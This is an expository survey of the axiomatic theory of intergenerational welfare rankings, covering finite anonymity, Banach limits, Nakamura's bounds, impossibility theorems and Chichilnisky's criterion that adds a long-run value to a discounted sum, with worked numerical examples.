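Suppose a planner ranks streams by a weighting $\mu$ and accepts finite anonymity. Swapping periods $s$ and $t$ turns a stream with one unit in period $s$ and nothing elsewhere into the stream with its one unit in period $t$, so $\mu(\{s\}) = \mu(\{t\})$. Every period has the same mass, which must be zero because the sum of enough equal positive masses would exceed one. So $\mu$ is purely finitely additive and $\lambda = 1$.

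Conversely, if every period has mass zero, permuting finitely many periods changes only finitely many entries and leaves the value unchanged. A weighting therefore satisfies finite anonymity exactly when $\lambda = 1$. Even $\lambda = 0.99$ fails, because the masses of the infinitely many periods then add up to 0.01 and cannot all be equal.

A similar result holds without linearity. *Limit representations of intergenerational equity* (Sakai 2016) combines finite anonymity with uniform Pareto, continuity in the sup norm and weak non-substitution, which says that a loss to the first generation never makes a stream worse if every later generation gains the same amount $\varepsilon > 0$. Sakai proves that under these axioms, no finite group of generations can affect the ranking.

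The proof imposes losses on one generation at a time. First, the first generation falls to a very low level while all later ones gain a little. Finite anonymity allows the first two generations to be swapped, and the new first generation then falls in the same way. After $s$ rounds, $s$ generations are near the low level and everyone else has gained $s$ small amounts, which can add up to less than any chosen $\varepsilon$. No round makes the stream worse, so a uniform gain of $\varepsilon$ after period $s$ outweighs any losses before it. By continuity, the early losses then have no effect on the ranking. Ranking streams by their worst period satisfies Sakai's other axioms but violates weak non-substitution, and under that ranking early periods do matter.

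### Banach limits

Finite anonymity allows many weightings. *Asymptotic properties of welfare relations* (Petri 2018) points out that it permits a strict preference between the streams $(1,0,1,0,\dots)$ and $(0,1,0,1,\dots)$, although half of the generations receive one unit in each stream.

Banach limits, whose value $I(x)$ does not change when the first period is dropped, value both streams at 1/2 and so exclude this preference. Repeated shifts turn a stream with a single unit into the zero stream, so every Banach limit gives each period mass zero and therefore satisfies finite anonymity.

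Shift invariance also restricts the values of other streams. The average of $x$ and its first $n-1$ shifts has the same value as $x$, and its entry in period $t$ is the average of $x$ over the $n$ periods starting at $t$. So for every $n$, $I(x)$ lies between the infimum and the supremum of these averages. If a project pays one unit in every hundredth period, each window of 100 periods averages 0.01, so every Banach limit assigns the project a value of 0.01.

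A Banach limit can differ from the long-run average because it can be built from windows that are untypical of the whole stream. Let a stream have $n$ consecutive ones starting in period $4^n$, for $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, and zeros elsewhere. Only 45 of the first million periods have utility 1, and the share of ones tends to zero. Value every bounded stream by its average over the periods of the $n$-th run, taking the limit along a free ultrafilter as $n$ grows. Shifting a stream by one period replaces only one of the $n$ entries in this average, so the effect tends to zero and the valuation is a Banach limit. It gives the example stream the value 1, since its utility is 1 throughout every run.

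### Nakamura's bounds

To tie the value to long-run frequency, start from the average of the first $T$ periods,

$$\mu_T(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} x_t .$$

If $\mu_T(x)$ converges, its limit is the Cesàro average. If it does not, one can still require

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \mu_T(x) \;\le\; I(x) \;\le\; \limsup_{T\to\infty} \mu_T(x).$$

Nakamura proves (Theorem 4) that an ordering of the bounded streams has a linear representation within these bounds exactly when it satisfies five axioms: uniform Pareto, finite anonymity, sup-norm continuity, full additivity and *mean consistency*. Under full additivity, adding the same stream to both sides preserves a ranking. Mean consistency, the new axiom, involves replacing every entry of $x$ and $y$ after the first $T$ with the mean of that stream's first $T$ entries. If the altered $x$ is at least as good as the altered $y$ for all large $T$,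 then $x$ must be at least as good as $y$.

Uniform Pareto, continuity and full additivity yield a weighting, and finite anonymity gives each period zero mass. The altered $x$ is constant after its first $T$ entries, which together have zero mass, so its value is that constant, $\mu_T(x)$. Mean consistency then implies that $I(x) \ge I(y)$ whenever $\mu_T(x) \ge \mu_T(y)$ for all large $T$. Let $y$ be a constant $c$ below $\liminf \mu_T(x)$. Then $I(x) \ge c$, and since $c$ can be arbitrarily close to the liminf, $I(x) \ge \liminf \mu_T(x)$. Applying this bound to $-x$ gives $I(x) \le \limsup \mu_T(x)$.

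Conversely, suppose $I$ satisfies the bounds and $\mu_T(x) \ge \mu_T(y)$ for all large $T$. Then the averages of $x - y$ have a non-negative liminf, so $I(x) \ge I(y)$.

All of Nakamura's weightings are Banach limits, because removing the first period of a stream doesn't change its value. If $x'$ is $x$ without its first period, then $\mu_T(x - x') = (x_0 - x_T)/T$, which tends to zero as $T$ grows.

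For streams that have a Cesàro average, Nakamura replaces full additivity with the much weaker condition that adding the same amount to the same period of two streams preserves their ranking. Together with finite anonymity, this implies that a transfer between two generations leaves a stream equally good. For example, two streams might start with $(3,1)$ and $(2,2)$ and be identical afterwards. Adding 1 to the second period of each gives $(3,2)$ and $(2,3)$, which are permutations of each other, so the original streams were equally good. Replacing each of the first $T$ entries with their mean therefore doesn't change a stream's rank, and mean consistency then allows streams to be ranked by their Cesàro averages.

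Outside that domain, the weaker axiom also allows non-linear rules, such as ranking streams by $\liminf \mu_T(x)$. This rule has an explicit formula, whereas Nakamura's proof that the linear rules exist uses the axiom of choice.

### Two theorems with the same bounds

Nakamura's Theorem 5 uses different axioms of fairness and consistency. *Periodic anonymity* applies to streams that repeat a finite cycle, and requires indifference to the order of entries within the cycle. *Fixed-step replication consistency* compares streams by repeating their first $kT$ entries forever. If, for some $k$, the repeated version of $x$ is at least as good as that of $y$ for every $T$, then $x$ must be at least as good as $y$. With uniform Pareto, continuity and full additivity, these axioms lead to

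$$\sup_{k}\, \liminf_{T\to\infty} \mu_{kT}(x) \;\le\; I(x) \;\le\; \inf_{k}\, \limsup_{T\to\infty} \mu_{kT}(x).$$

Nakamura describes these bounds as more stringent than those of Theorem 4. For bounded streams they are in fact identical. Suppose $|x_t| \le M$, and let $kn$ be the last multiple of $k$ that does not exceed $T$. At most $k-1$ entries separate the two dates, so

$$|\mu_T(x) - \mu_{kn}(x)| \;\le\; \frac{2M(k-1)}{T},$$

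which tends to zero as $T$ grows. For $k = 10$, $M = 1$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the difference is at most 0.0018. Stopping only at multiples of $k$ therefore changes neither the liminf nor the limsup, and the two theorems characterise the same orderings.

Both theorems concern only bounded streams, and this restriction is essential. For $(1,-1,2,-2,3,-3,\dots)$, the average is zero at every even $T$ but tends to $1/2$ along odd $T$, so the bounds for $k=1$ and $k=2$ differ.

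### Alternating blocks of doubling length

The choice between these weightings matters for streams whose averages do not converge. One such stream has utility 1 for one period, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 0 for the next eight, and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. At the end of each block of zeros, exactly one third of the periods so far have had utility 1. At the ends of the blocks of ones, the shares are 1, 5/7, 21/31 and 85/127, which tend to 2/3. The average rises during each block of ones and falls during each block of zeros, so its liminf is 1/3 and its limsup is 2/3.

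Nakamura's weightings can give this stream any value from 1/3 to 2/3 and no other. The limit of $\mu_T$ along an ultrafilter that contains the set of dates on which the blocks of zeros end gives the stream 1/3. The limit along an ultrafilter that contains the set of dates on which the blocks of ones end gives it 2/3, and mixtures of these two limits give every value in between.

Banach limits can give the block stream any value from 0 to 1. The *block weighting* assigns each stream the limit, along a free ultrafilter as $j$ grows, of its average over the $j$-th block of ones. It is a Banach limit for the same reason as before, and it gives the block stream the value 1. Using the blocks of zeros instead gives the value 0. Banach limits are purely finitely additive because they put zero mass on every period, so the larger class of all purely finitely additive weightings also allows the full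 range.

A planner who wants a narrower range of values could use limits of discounted values instead. Nakamura shows that as $\delta$ approaches one, the discounted value $V_\delta(x)$ stays within the limiting bounds of the averages, so an ultrafilter limit of discounted values is one of Nakamura's weightings. For the block stream, $V_\delta$ still oscillates in this limit, but only between about 0.497 and 0.503, because geometric weights smooth out the sharp cut-off at $T$ that makes the averages swing.

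### Lauwers's wider class of permutations

One could also strengthen equal treatment by requiring invariance under infinite permutations, but no weighting is invariant under all of them. Some permutation maps any infinite set of periods with an infinite complement onto any other such set, so all these sets would have the same weight. If we split $\mathbb{N}$ into three infinite sets, each would weigh 1/3. The union of two of them would then weigh 2/3 by additivity, but also 1/3 because it too is infinite with an infinite complement.

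Non-linear rules can satisfy this stronger anonymity, but the 2014 survey by Lauwers shows that they must then treat a stream in which 99 of every 100 generations have utility 1 and the rest have 0 as exactly as good as one in which only 1 of every 100 has utility 1. Lauwers (2011), in *Strong anonymity and infinite streams*, argues that equal treatment should cover equally large groups of generations as well as single ones, and measures the size of a group by its long-run frequency. This frequency has meaning because generations, unlike the members of an unordered population, come in a sequence, so an event that happens every week differs from one that happens every year even though both happen infinitely often.

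This argument supports *bounded anonymity*, which requires indifference to every permutation that moves only a vanishing share of the first $n$ periods past period $n$. One example is swapping each even period with its odd neighbour. Petri proves that such permutations leave long-run averages unchanged. As many entries enter the first $n$ periods as leave, so if $|x_t| \le M$ and $m$ entries leave, the sum over those periods changes by at most $2Mm$. The average then changes by at most $2Mm/n$, which tends to zero because $m/n$ does. All of Nakamura's weightings therefore satisfy bounded anonymity.

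*Topological aggregation, the case of an infinite population* (Lauwers, 1997) identifies the linear rules with this property, for utilities between 0 and 1, as the "medial limits". Nakamura credits Lauwers's 1995 and 1998 papers with characterising the class in Theorem 4 by linearity, a Pareto axiom and invariance under permutations $\pi$ with $\pi(t)/t \to 1$.

Linearity and bounded anonymity do not imply Nakamura's bounds. The block weighting satisfies both conditions, because a bounded permutation moves only a vanishing share of entries into or out of the $j$-th block of ones. Yet it gives the block stream the value 1, well above 2/3. It also satisfies the Pareto axiom that Petri attributes to Lauwers, under which a gain of at least $\varepsilon$ to a set of generations with positive long-run frequency is an improvement. But the block weighting violates mean consistency. From $T = 8$ onwards,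 every average of the block stream is below 0.7, so mean consistency requires the constant stream 0.7 to be at least as good as the block stream.

Bounded anonymity does guarantee agreement with the Cesàro average wherever that average exists. To prove this, divide time into blocks whose lengths grow without limit but become negligible relative to their starting dates. Rearranging periods within blocks is then a bounded permutation. Given a set $A$, spread its members evenly within each block, rotate every block one step at a time, and average $N$ of the resulting streams. Each entry of this average is within $1/N$ of $A$'s share of its block, except in finitely many short blocks. Since $N$ is arbitrary, $A$ has the same value as the stream that gives every period its block's share of $A$. By linearity and continuity, any stream has the same value as its block averages. If the stream has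 a Cesàro average and the blocks' relative lengths shrink slowly enough, the block averages converge to it.

| Weightings | Value of $(1,0,1,0,\dots)$ | Value of the block stream |
|---|---|---|
| Zero mass on every period | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Banach limits | 1/2 | 0 to 1 |
| Linear and boundedly anonymous | 1/2 | 0 to 1 |
| Nakamura's bounds | 1/2 | 1/3 to 2/3 |

### What equal treatment costs

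All of these weightings give zero value to gains that are limited to finitely many periods or that fade to zero. For example, an extra $1/(t+1)$ units in every period $t$ has zero value, even though everyone benefits and the total gain is infinite. Uniform Pareto is the only standard Pareto axiom that holds for every weighting with zero mass on each period.

Narrower classes guarantee somewhat more. If every run of $g$ consecutive periods contains a member of a set, every Banach limit values a gain of one unit in each period of the set at $1/g$ or more. If the gaps between members are unbounded, some Banach limit values that gain at zero. Nakamura's weightings value a gain of $\varepsilon$ in each period of a set at $\varepsilon d$ or more if the set has positive lower frequency, meaning that its share of the first $T$ periods has a liminf $d > 0$. Petri calls the corresponding axiom *weak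 asymptotic Pareto*.

Dropping linearity would not recover the stronger axioms. *Strong Pareto* says that one stream is better than another if it gives higher utility in some period and lower utility in none. In 1965 Peter Diamond published a theorem, which he attributed to Yaari, showing that no complete ordering satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and sup-norm continuity. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that, even without continuity, no real-valued function $W$ satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

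Utilities of 0 and 1 are enough to show this. List the rational numbers between 0 and 1 as $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$. For each real $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, let $x^\alpha$ have utility 1 in each period $t$ with $r_t < \alpha$ and 0 in the others, and let $z^\alpha$ be $x^\alpha$ with one of its zeros raised to 1. By strong Pareto, $W(z^\alpha) > W(x^\alpha)$.

If $\beta > \alpha$, infinitely many periods have utility 1 in $x^\beta$ and 0 in $x^\alpha$. Swapping two periods of $z^\alpha$ moves its additional unit to one of these periods. The resulting stream is as good as $z^\alpha$ but worse than $x^\beta$, so $W(x^\beta) > W(z^\alpha)$. The intervals from $W(x^\alpha)$ to $W(z^\alpha)$ for different values of $\alpha$ therefore don't overlap. Each must contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are uncountably many values of $\alpha$ and only countably many rationals.

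Diamond's theorem follows because, as Lauwers notes in the survey, a complete ordering that is continuous and strongly Paretian has a real-valued representation. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel strengthened the theorem in 2003 by showing that continuity and finite anonymity conflict even with *weak Pareto*, which requires a strict preference only when utility rises in every period.

### Accepting a weaker Pareto axiom

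Nakamura gives up strong Pareto to keep completeness and continuity, which he regards as ethically appealing and possibly essential for applications. Petri defends this choice more directly, arguing that society is not clearly better off if only generations 10, 100, 1,000 and so on gain, because the distance between successive beneficiaries grows without limit. This argument is plausible for very sparse gains, but much less so for a benefit that reaches every generation and fades.

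The problem of fading benefits disappears if utility can take only finitely many levels, since any gain is then at least as large as the smallest difference between two levels. Petri shows that a real-valued, finitely anonymous rule can count every gain to a set of periods with positive lower frequency as an improvement, however small the individual gains, if and only if the number of utility levels is finite. The restriction does not help with gains to only finitely many periods.

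### Breaking ties by catching up

A planner can also keep the long-run average and break ties with a second test, as Lauwers suggests in the 2011 note. One candidate is the *catching-up criterion*, which Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965. It ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$ if, for all sufficiently large $T$, the total of $x$ over the first $T$ periods is at least that of $y$. The combined rule satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity, and it ranks the fading gain above no gain. The two tests never conflict if the weighting is one of Nakamura's, because $\mu_T(x) \ge \mu_T(y)$ for all large $T$ implies $I(x) \ge I(y)$.

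The combined rule is not continuous, because $(1,0,0,\dots)$ ranks above the zero stream but below every positive constant stream, as it does when period 0 alone breaks ties. How serious this is depends on whether continuity is a substantive requirement. Lauwers treats continuity as a technical condition that one can manipulate by choosing the topology, since every ordering is continuous in the discrete topology.

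The rule is also incomplete. The streams $(1,0,2,0,2,\dots)$ and $(0,2,0,2,0,\dots)$ both have average 1, and the difference between their running totals alternates between $1$ and $-1$, so neither total stays ahead of the other.

The tie-break also brings back a preference for early benefits. It ranks $(1,0,1,0,\dots)$ above $(0,1,0,1,\dots)$ because the first stream's running total is ahead at odd dates and tied at even dates. Comparing totals only at even dates would make the two streams equally good. But Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, note that a ranking that treats them as equally good violates either strong Pareto or stationarity, the condition that removing a common first entry from two streams does not change their ranking.

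Lauwers's survey gives the derivation. Let $a = (1,0,1,0,\dots)$ and $c = (0,1,0,1,\dots)$, and suppose $a \sim c$. Swapping the first two entries of $a$ gives $b = (0,1,1,0,1,0,\dots)$, so $b \sim a \sim c$. Both $b$ and $c$ start with 0. Removing that 0 from each leaves $(1,1,0,1,0,\dots) \sim (1,0,1,0,\dots) = a$, and therefore $(1,1,0,1,0,\dots) \sim c$. But $(1,1,0,1,0,\dots)$ is $c$ with one more unit in the first period, so strong Pareto ranks it above $c$.

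Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, object to any criterion that depends on the order of periods. Ramsey's case for impartiality was that position in time should not matter. Moreover, if one generation contained infinitely many people, there would be no natural order in which to add up their utilities. Goodman and Lederman require that the ranking of two streams stay the same when the same permutation, finite or infinite, is applied to both. Swapping each odd period with the one after it turns $(1,0,1,0,\dots)$ into $(0,1,0,1,\dots)$ and vice versa, so under this requirement neither can be strictly better.

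Combined with strong Pareto, this requirement rules out every complete ordering. For streams with finitely many utility levels, Goodman and Lederman find the most decisive relation that satisfies both conditions and is preserved under mixing with a common stream. It ranks two streams only if finitely many generations gain or finitely many lose. Suppose 99 of every 100 generations gain one unit and the other loses one. Under Nakamura's weightings, this change is worth 0.98, but Goodman and Lederman's relation leaves it unranked. A planner who uses the order of time can approve such policies.

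### Sums in the hyperreals

Basu and Mitra's argument uses rationals to separate real values and relies on there being only countably many of them, so it does not apply to values in a larger number system. *Sustainable preferences via nondiscounted, hyperreal intergenerational welfare functions* defines a hyperreal-valued welfare function that is complete, satisfies Pareto and does not discount. Ord values a stream by the hyperreal that its sequence of running totals represents. Two sequences represent the same hyperreal if the set of positions where they agree belongs to a fixed free ultrafilter. Adding 7 units to one period raises every running total from that period on by 7, so the value rises by exactly 7. A finite permutation changes only finitely many running totals, so the value stays the same.

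These sums refine a long-run average. Dividing the value of a stream $x$ by $\omega$, the hyperreal represented by the sequence $1, 2, 3, \dots$, gives the hyperreal represented by the sequence of averages $\mu_1(x), \mu_2(x), \dots$. The real number closest to this quotient is the limit of the averages along the ultrafilter, which is one of Nakamura's weightings. So if that weighting ranks one bounded stream strictly above another, the hyperreal sum does too. The fading gain has an infinite total, but its ratio to $\omega$ is infinitesimal, so its real-valued average is zero.

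However, some rankings depend on the ultrafilter. For $(1,0,2,0,2,\dots)$ and $(0,2,0,2,0,\dots)$, the difference between the totals is $1$ if the odd numbers form a big set and $-1$ if the even numbers do. Ord treats a claim as determinately true only if it holds for every free ultrafilter. A set is big under every free ultrafilter exactly when it leaves out only finitely many numbers, so one stream is determinately at least as good as another exactly when the catching-up criterion ranks it at least as high.

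## Combining discounting with concern for the distant future: Chichilnisky's criterion

Finite anonymity requires the weight at infinity to be one, while monotone continuity requires it to be zero. In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, Chichilnisky (1995) proposed axioms that rule out both values. The resulting criterion adds a long-run value to a discounted sum, and economists have applied it to climate policy and natural resources.

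With finitely many generations, one could use weights that decline over time and give the last generation extra weight. An infinite stream has no last generation, but a purely finitely additive measure can supply the extra weight. Chichilnisky motivates the criterion this way in *What Is Sustainable Development?* (1997) and proves the main theorem there.

### The axioms

Let all utilities lie between 0 and a fixed bound $M$. For streams $x$ and $u$, write $x_{<K}u$ for the stream that agrees with $x$ before period $K$ and with $u$ from then on. The two main axioms say that a ranking must have neither of these properties:

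- *Dictatorship of the present.* Whenever $x \succ y$, there is a date $N$ such that $x_{<K}u \succ y_{<K}v$ for every $K \ge N$ and all streams $u$ and $v$.
- *Dictatorship of the future.* Whenever $x \succ y$, there is a date $N$ such that $u_{<K}x \succ v_{<K}y$ for every $K \ge N$ and all streams $u$ and $v$.

The first property depends on the bound $M$. If later utilities could be arbitrarily large, then for any preference and any date, some $v$ used from that date on would reverse the preference, and discounting would not count as a dictatorship of the present.

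Chichilnisky also assumes sensitivity, continuity in the sup norm, and linearity. Sensitivity is strong Pareto, and it has to cover gains in infinitely many periods as well as in one. For example, twice the discounted value minus a Banach limit rises whenever utility rises in a single period, but it falls if the gain is permanent and starts late enough.

Chichilnisky calls linearity "independence". Informally, this means that the rate at which a planner trades one generation's utility for another's must not depend on how well off those generations are. The formal axiom is stronger, since it requires the ranking to have the same indifference surfaces as a continuous linear functional. The rule $V_\delta(x) + \liminf x$ isn't linear, but it satisfies the informal version because changing utilities in two periods never affects the liminf.

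### From the axioms to the formula

Linearity and continuity provide a continuous linear functional $W$ that represents the ranking. By sensitivity, $W$ is positive on every non-negative stream except zero, so we can scale it to give $(1,1,1,\dots)$ the value 1. By Hildebrandt's theorem, $W$ is then the integral against a weighting $\mu$, and the Yosida-Hewitt decomposition splits $\mu$ in two. If $0 < \lambda < 1$, dividing each part by its mass gives

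$$W(x) = (1-\lambda)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} w_t x_t + \lambda\,\varphi(x),$$

where the $w_t$ add up to one and $\varphi$ is the integral against a purely finitely additive weighting. Sensitivity makes every $w_t$ positive. It remains to show that $\lambda$ is neither 0 nor 1.

Suppose $\lambda = 0$ and $x \succ y$. As in the argument about monotone continuity, changes from a late enough period onwards move each stream's value by less than half the gap between $W(x)$ and $W(y)$, so they cannot reverse the preference. Hence $W$ is a dictatorship of the present.

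If $\lambda > 0$, it is not, for the same reason that such a ranking is not myopic. The constant stream $\lambda M/2$ is better than the zero stream, but raising the zero stream's utilities to $M$ from period $K$ onwards reverses their order, however late $K$ is.

At the other extreme, if $\lambda = 1$, changing a stream in finitely many periods does not change its value, so $W$ is a dictatorship of the future. If $\lambda < 1$, it is not, because some period $t$ has positive mass $m$. The constant stream $mM/2$ ranks above the zero stream, but raising the zero stream's utility to $M$ in period $t$ alone gives it the value $mM$ and reverses the ranking.

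Each dictatorship therefore corresponds to a missing part of the decomposition. Conversely, every such formula with $0 < \lambda < 1$ and all $w_t$ positive satisfies the axioms. The axiom against dictatorship of the future is redundant, because sensitivity already gives each period positive mass. Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky (1999), in *Intergenerational Choice*, state this as a corollary. They also apply the test to smooth non-linear criteria by taking the derivative at each stream and separating its mass on $\mathbb{N}$ from its mass on the points added at infinity.

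### A good start and a poor future

Take $w_t = 0.05 \times 0.95^t$, which is discounting with $\delta = 0.95$. Plan A gives 10 in every period. Plan B gives 12 for 50 periods and 5 ever after. The discounted value of B is

$$12\,(1 - 0.95^{50}) + 5 \times 0.95^{50} \approx 11.46,$$

so discounting ranks B above A. Since B converges to 5, its long-run value is 5 for every choice of $\varphi$. Its total value is $11.46 - 6.46\lambda$, and A is better once $\lambda$ exceeds $1.46/6.46 \approx 0.226$.

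The example also illustrates the dictatorship of the present. If utilities range from 0 to 12, discounting still favours B even if everyone from period 38 onwards gets 0 under B and 12 under A.

A planner could also rank A above B by raising $\delta$ above about 0.975, but whatever the new $\delta$, a long enough good stretch would make B better again. Setting $\lambda$ above $2/7 \approx 0.286$ prevents this, because the value of B approaches $12 - 7\lambda$ as the good stretch grows, and this limit is then below A's value of 10. With $\lambda = 0.25$, A is better than the original B, but B overtakes it if the good stretch lasts 60 periods or more.

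### What the axioms leave open

The theorem allows any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, and therefore either ranking of A and B. Botzen, van den Bergh and Chichilnisky (2017), in *Climate policy without intertemporal dictatorship*, call the size of this weight an "unresolved difficult issue". They tested several weights in DICE, William Nordhaus's climate-economy model, using utility in the year 2200 in place of the long-run value. With a weight of 1/60 on that term, the best policy was the same as under ordinary discounting, and warming levelled off at about 3.5°C. With a weight of $10^{-10}$ on the discounted sum, warming was about one degree lower, close to the result without discounting. At $10^{-11}$, it peaked at about 1°C.

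These tiny numbers partly reflect the model's units. The year 2200 is also a finite date, so any weight placed on it is countably additive. In an infinite model, the same weighting would have $\lambda = 0$ and count as a dictatorship of the present.

Chichilnisky (2009), in *Avoiding extinction*, interprets $\lambda$ through a survival constraint. Maximising discounted utility subject to a constraint on long-run survival is equivalent to maximising a criterion of this type, and the weight on the long run corresponds to the marginal utility of a resource at the point of extinction. On this account $\lambda$ depends on which plans are feasible, so a planner cannot choose it on ethical grounds alone.

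The axioms don't fix the dated weights either, beyond requiring them to be positive with a finite sum. With $w_t = 1/((t+1)(t+2))$ in place of geometric weights, A overtakes B only at $\lambda \approx 0.271$. Chichilnisky cites evidence that the discount rates people apply fall from 15 percent or more over a few years to about 2 percent over a century, and suggests weights proportional to a power of $t$. The exponent must be below $-1$ for these weights to have a finite sum. Chichilnisky says any negative exponent is enough, but the weights $1/t$ have an infinite sum.

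The choice of $\varphi$ matters for streams that do not converge. Take the earlier stream with doubling blocks, and let plan C give 12 in its blocks of ones and 5 in its blocks of zeros. Let plan D give 8.5 in every period. The discounted value of C is about 8.55, and its long-run value under Nakamura's weightings can be anything from $5 + 7/3 \approx 7.33$ to $5 + 14/3 \approx 9.67$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the total value of C is therefore between about 8.24 and 8.83. Two planners who agree on $\delta$, $\lambda$ and every axiom can thus rank the plans differently. One who takes the long-run average at the ends of the blocks of zeros prefers D, and one who takes it at the ends of the blocks of ones prefers C.

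Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky describe a worse case, in which $\varphi$ is a Banach limit computed from the even periods only. This criterion passes both tests, yet its long-run part gives no weight to half of all generations. They suggest reading the odd periods as generations that live after some catastrophe and the even periods as those that live if it never happens.

No measure can give positive long-run weight to every infinite group of periods, by the counting argument behind Leonetti and Orhan's theorem. But a measure can do this for any countable list of infinite groups, by mixing ultrafilter measures, one concentrated on each group, with positive weights. Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky need only countably many groups, because they arrange possible events in a tree and protect the consequences of each event that can lead to an endless future.

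### How much depends on linearity

Chichilnisky uses discounted utility plus the liminf in the existence proof and lists the liminf among examples of purely finitely additive measures. But the liminf isn't additive, as Lauwers points out, and the alternating streams show this as they do for the worst-period rule. Discounted utility plus the liminf still satisfies both non-dictatorship axioms and sensitivity, so those axioms alone do not imply the theorem's formula. If one also gives up completeness, many more rules satisfy them, including versions of catching up.

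*Sustainable discounted utilitarianism* shows that concern for the distant future does not even require a separate long-run term. Under this rule, the first generation counts only if it is no better off than the future is worth. If $x'$ is the stream $x$ without its first period, then

$$S(x) = \begin{cases} (1-\delta)\,x_0 + \delta S(x') & \text{if } x_0 \le S(x'), \\ S(x') & \text{if } x_0 > S(x'). \end{cases}$$

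Plan B is worth 5 from period 50 onwards. The generation just before has 12, which is more than 5, so it does not count, and neither does any earlier one. B is therefore worth 5 in total, however long its good stretch lasts, while A is worth 10. *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* proves that every rule in a broader class of such rules satisfies both of Chichilnisky's non-dictatorship axioms. The drawback is a loss of sensitivity, since raising B's early utility from 12 to 13 adds nothing to its value.

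There are also direct reasons to doubt linearity. Lauwers reports an example of Geir Asheim's in which a planner prefers $(0, 0.75, 1, 1, \dots)$ to $(0.25, 0.25, 1, 1, \dots)$. If utility falls from 1 to 0.25 for every generation from the third on in both streams, linearity requires the planner to keep the same preference. But in the first stream, this change moves the second generation from second worst off to best off, which might reasonably affect whether the first generation should go down to 0 for its sake.

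Chichilnisky answers that linearity serves only to keep the criterion simple, that discounted utilitarianism already assumes it, and that each generation's utility can still be any function of its consumption. A planner can therefore give less weight to an extra unit of consumption when it goes to a rich generation. But this does not help someone who cares about inequality in utility itself.

### Unequal weights on generations

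The criterion also violates finite anonymity. With $\delta = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, period 0 has weight 0.0375, about 13 times the weight of period 50. The ratio is the same under discounting alone, because $\lambda$ scales all the dated weights equally, so Ramsey's objection applies to any two generations just as strongly. The "equal treatment" in the subtitle of *Avoiding extinction* refers to the present and the future as wholes.

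Basu and Mitra's theorem makes some violation unavoidable for a sensitive criterion with real values. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, give a more positive defence of declining weights. They imagine an impartial person who does not know which individual in history he or she will be. Infinitely many people cannot all have equal chances, so the paper equalises the chances conditional on each person's generation coming into existence. If $\sigma_t$ is the probability that humanity survives to period $t$, each person in that period has a weight proportional to $\sigma_t$. These weights exist exactly when the expected number of people who will ever live is finite.

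This defence justifies discounting only at the rate of extinction risk. A discount factor of 0.95 would need a 5 percent risk in every period. Botzen and colleagues associate an annual rate of 0.1 percent with the Stern Review on climate change. If each period is a year and the risk of extinction equals that rate, B is worth only about 5.34, so A is better even without any weight at infinity.

Chichilnisky and colleagues extend the idea to the long-run term by treating its weight as the probability $\omega$ that extinction never happens. The value is expected total utility if humanity dies out and a mixture of the liminf and the limsup if it does not. Using this mixture avoids choosing a $\varphi$ but gives up linearity.

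The weight $\omega$ differs from $\lambda$ because the first term of the paper's criterion is a total and the second is the utility level of one generation. Suppose that, given eventual extinction, humanity reaches period $t$ with probability $0.95^t$, and let each generation have one member. The dated weights then add up to 20, so A overtakes B only when $\omega$ exceeds about 0.85, although the corresponding $\lambda$ is still 0.226. A positive $\omega$ is also in tension with the paper's main argument, which assumes that the chance of survival tends to zero. That assumption makes $\omega = 0$ and the criterion a dictatorship of the present in Chichilnisky's sense.

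Even if the probability $\omega$ is positive, giving early generations no weight when humanity lasts forever requires a further ethical assumption.

### A ranking that changes one period later

Suppose A and B both start one period from now, after a first period that is the same under either plan, and let $\lambda = 0.22$. Today, B's advantage in the dated part is $0.78 \times 0.95 \times 1.46 \approx 1.08$ and its disadvantage in the long run is $0.22 \times 5 = 1.10$, so the planner prefers A. One period later, a planner who applies the same criterion afresh prefers B, because its advantage is now $0.78 \times 1.46 \approx 1.14$ and its disadvantage is still 1.10.

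Asheim and Ekeland (2015), in *Resource Conservation across Generations in a Ramsey-Chichilnisky Model*, explain the reversal. As the evaluation date advances, the weight on any given period rises, while the weight on the infinite future stays the same. Each generation therefore wants later ones to be more far-sighted than it is. If A and B start 50 periods from now, today's planner prefers A for any $\lambda$ above about 0.022, but the people alive then will prefer A only if $\lambda$ is above 0.226.

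For a linear criterion, this problem has no solution within the axioms. Suppose the ranking satisfies stationarity, so that removing a common first entry from two streams never changes their order. Then $W(0,x)$ and $W(x)$ are linear functions of $x$ that rank all streams alike, so $W(0,x) = kW(x)$ for some constant $k$. Taking $x = (1,1,1,\dots)$ gives $k = 1 - \mu(\{0\})$, which is less than 1 by sensitivity. One unit in every period from $n$ onwards is then worth $k^n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows, so $\lambda = 0$.

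Dropping linearity is not enough to avoid a dictatorship of the present. Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020) prove in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity* that any monotone, real-valued criterion satisfying continuity, strong Pareto and stationarity is a dictatorship of the present on convergent streams. Sustainable discounted utilitarianism satisfies stationarity and avoids the dictatorship only because it violates strong Pareto.

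A planner can avoid reversals by keeping the original weights instead of restarting the criterion. The share of the remaining weight that lies at infinity then grows. After $s$ periods it is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^s},$$

which rises from 0.22 to about 0.79 after 50 periods. Asheim and colleagues object that the ranking of two futures would then depend on how long ago someone first adopted the criterion, even if the futures themselves were the same.

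The extinction interpretation justifies this change because humanity, having survived for 50 periods, is more likely to be on a path without extinction. Starting from $\omega = 0.22$ and survival probabilities of $0.95^t$ on the other paths, Bayes's rule also raises the probability to about 0.79, and the updated criterion never reverses a ranking of future plans. This justification requires treating the weight as a probability. If the weight instead expresses an ethical commitment to the distant future, surviving another period is no evidence that it should increase.

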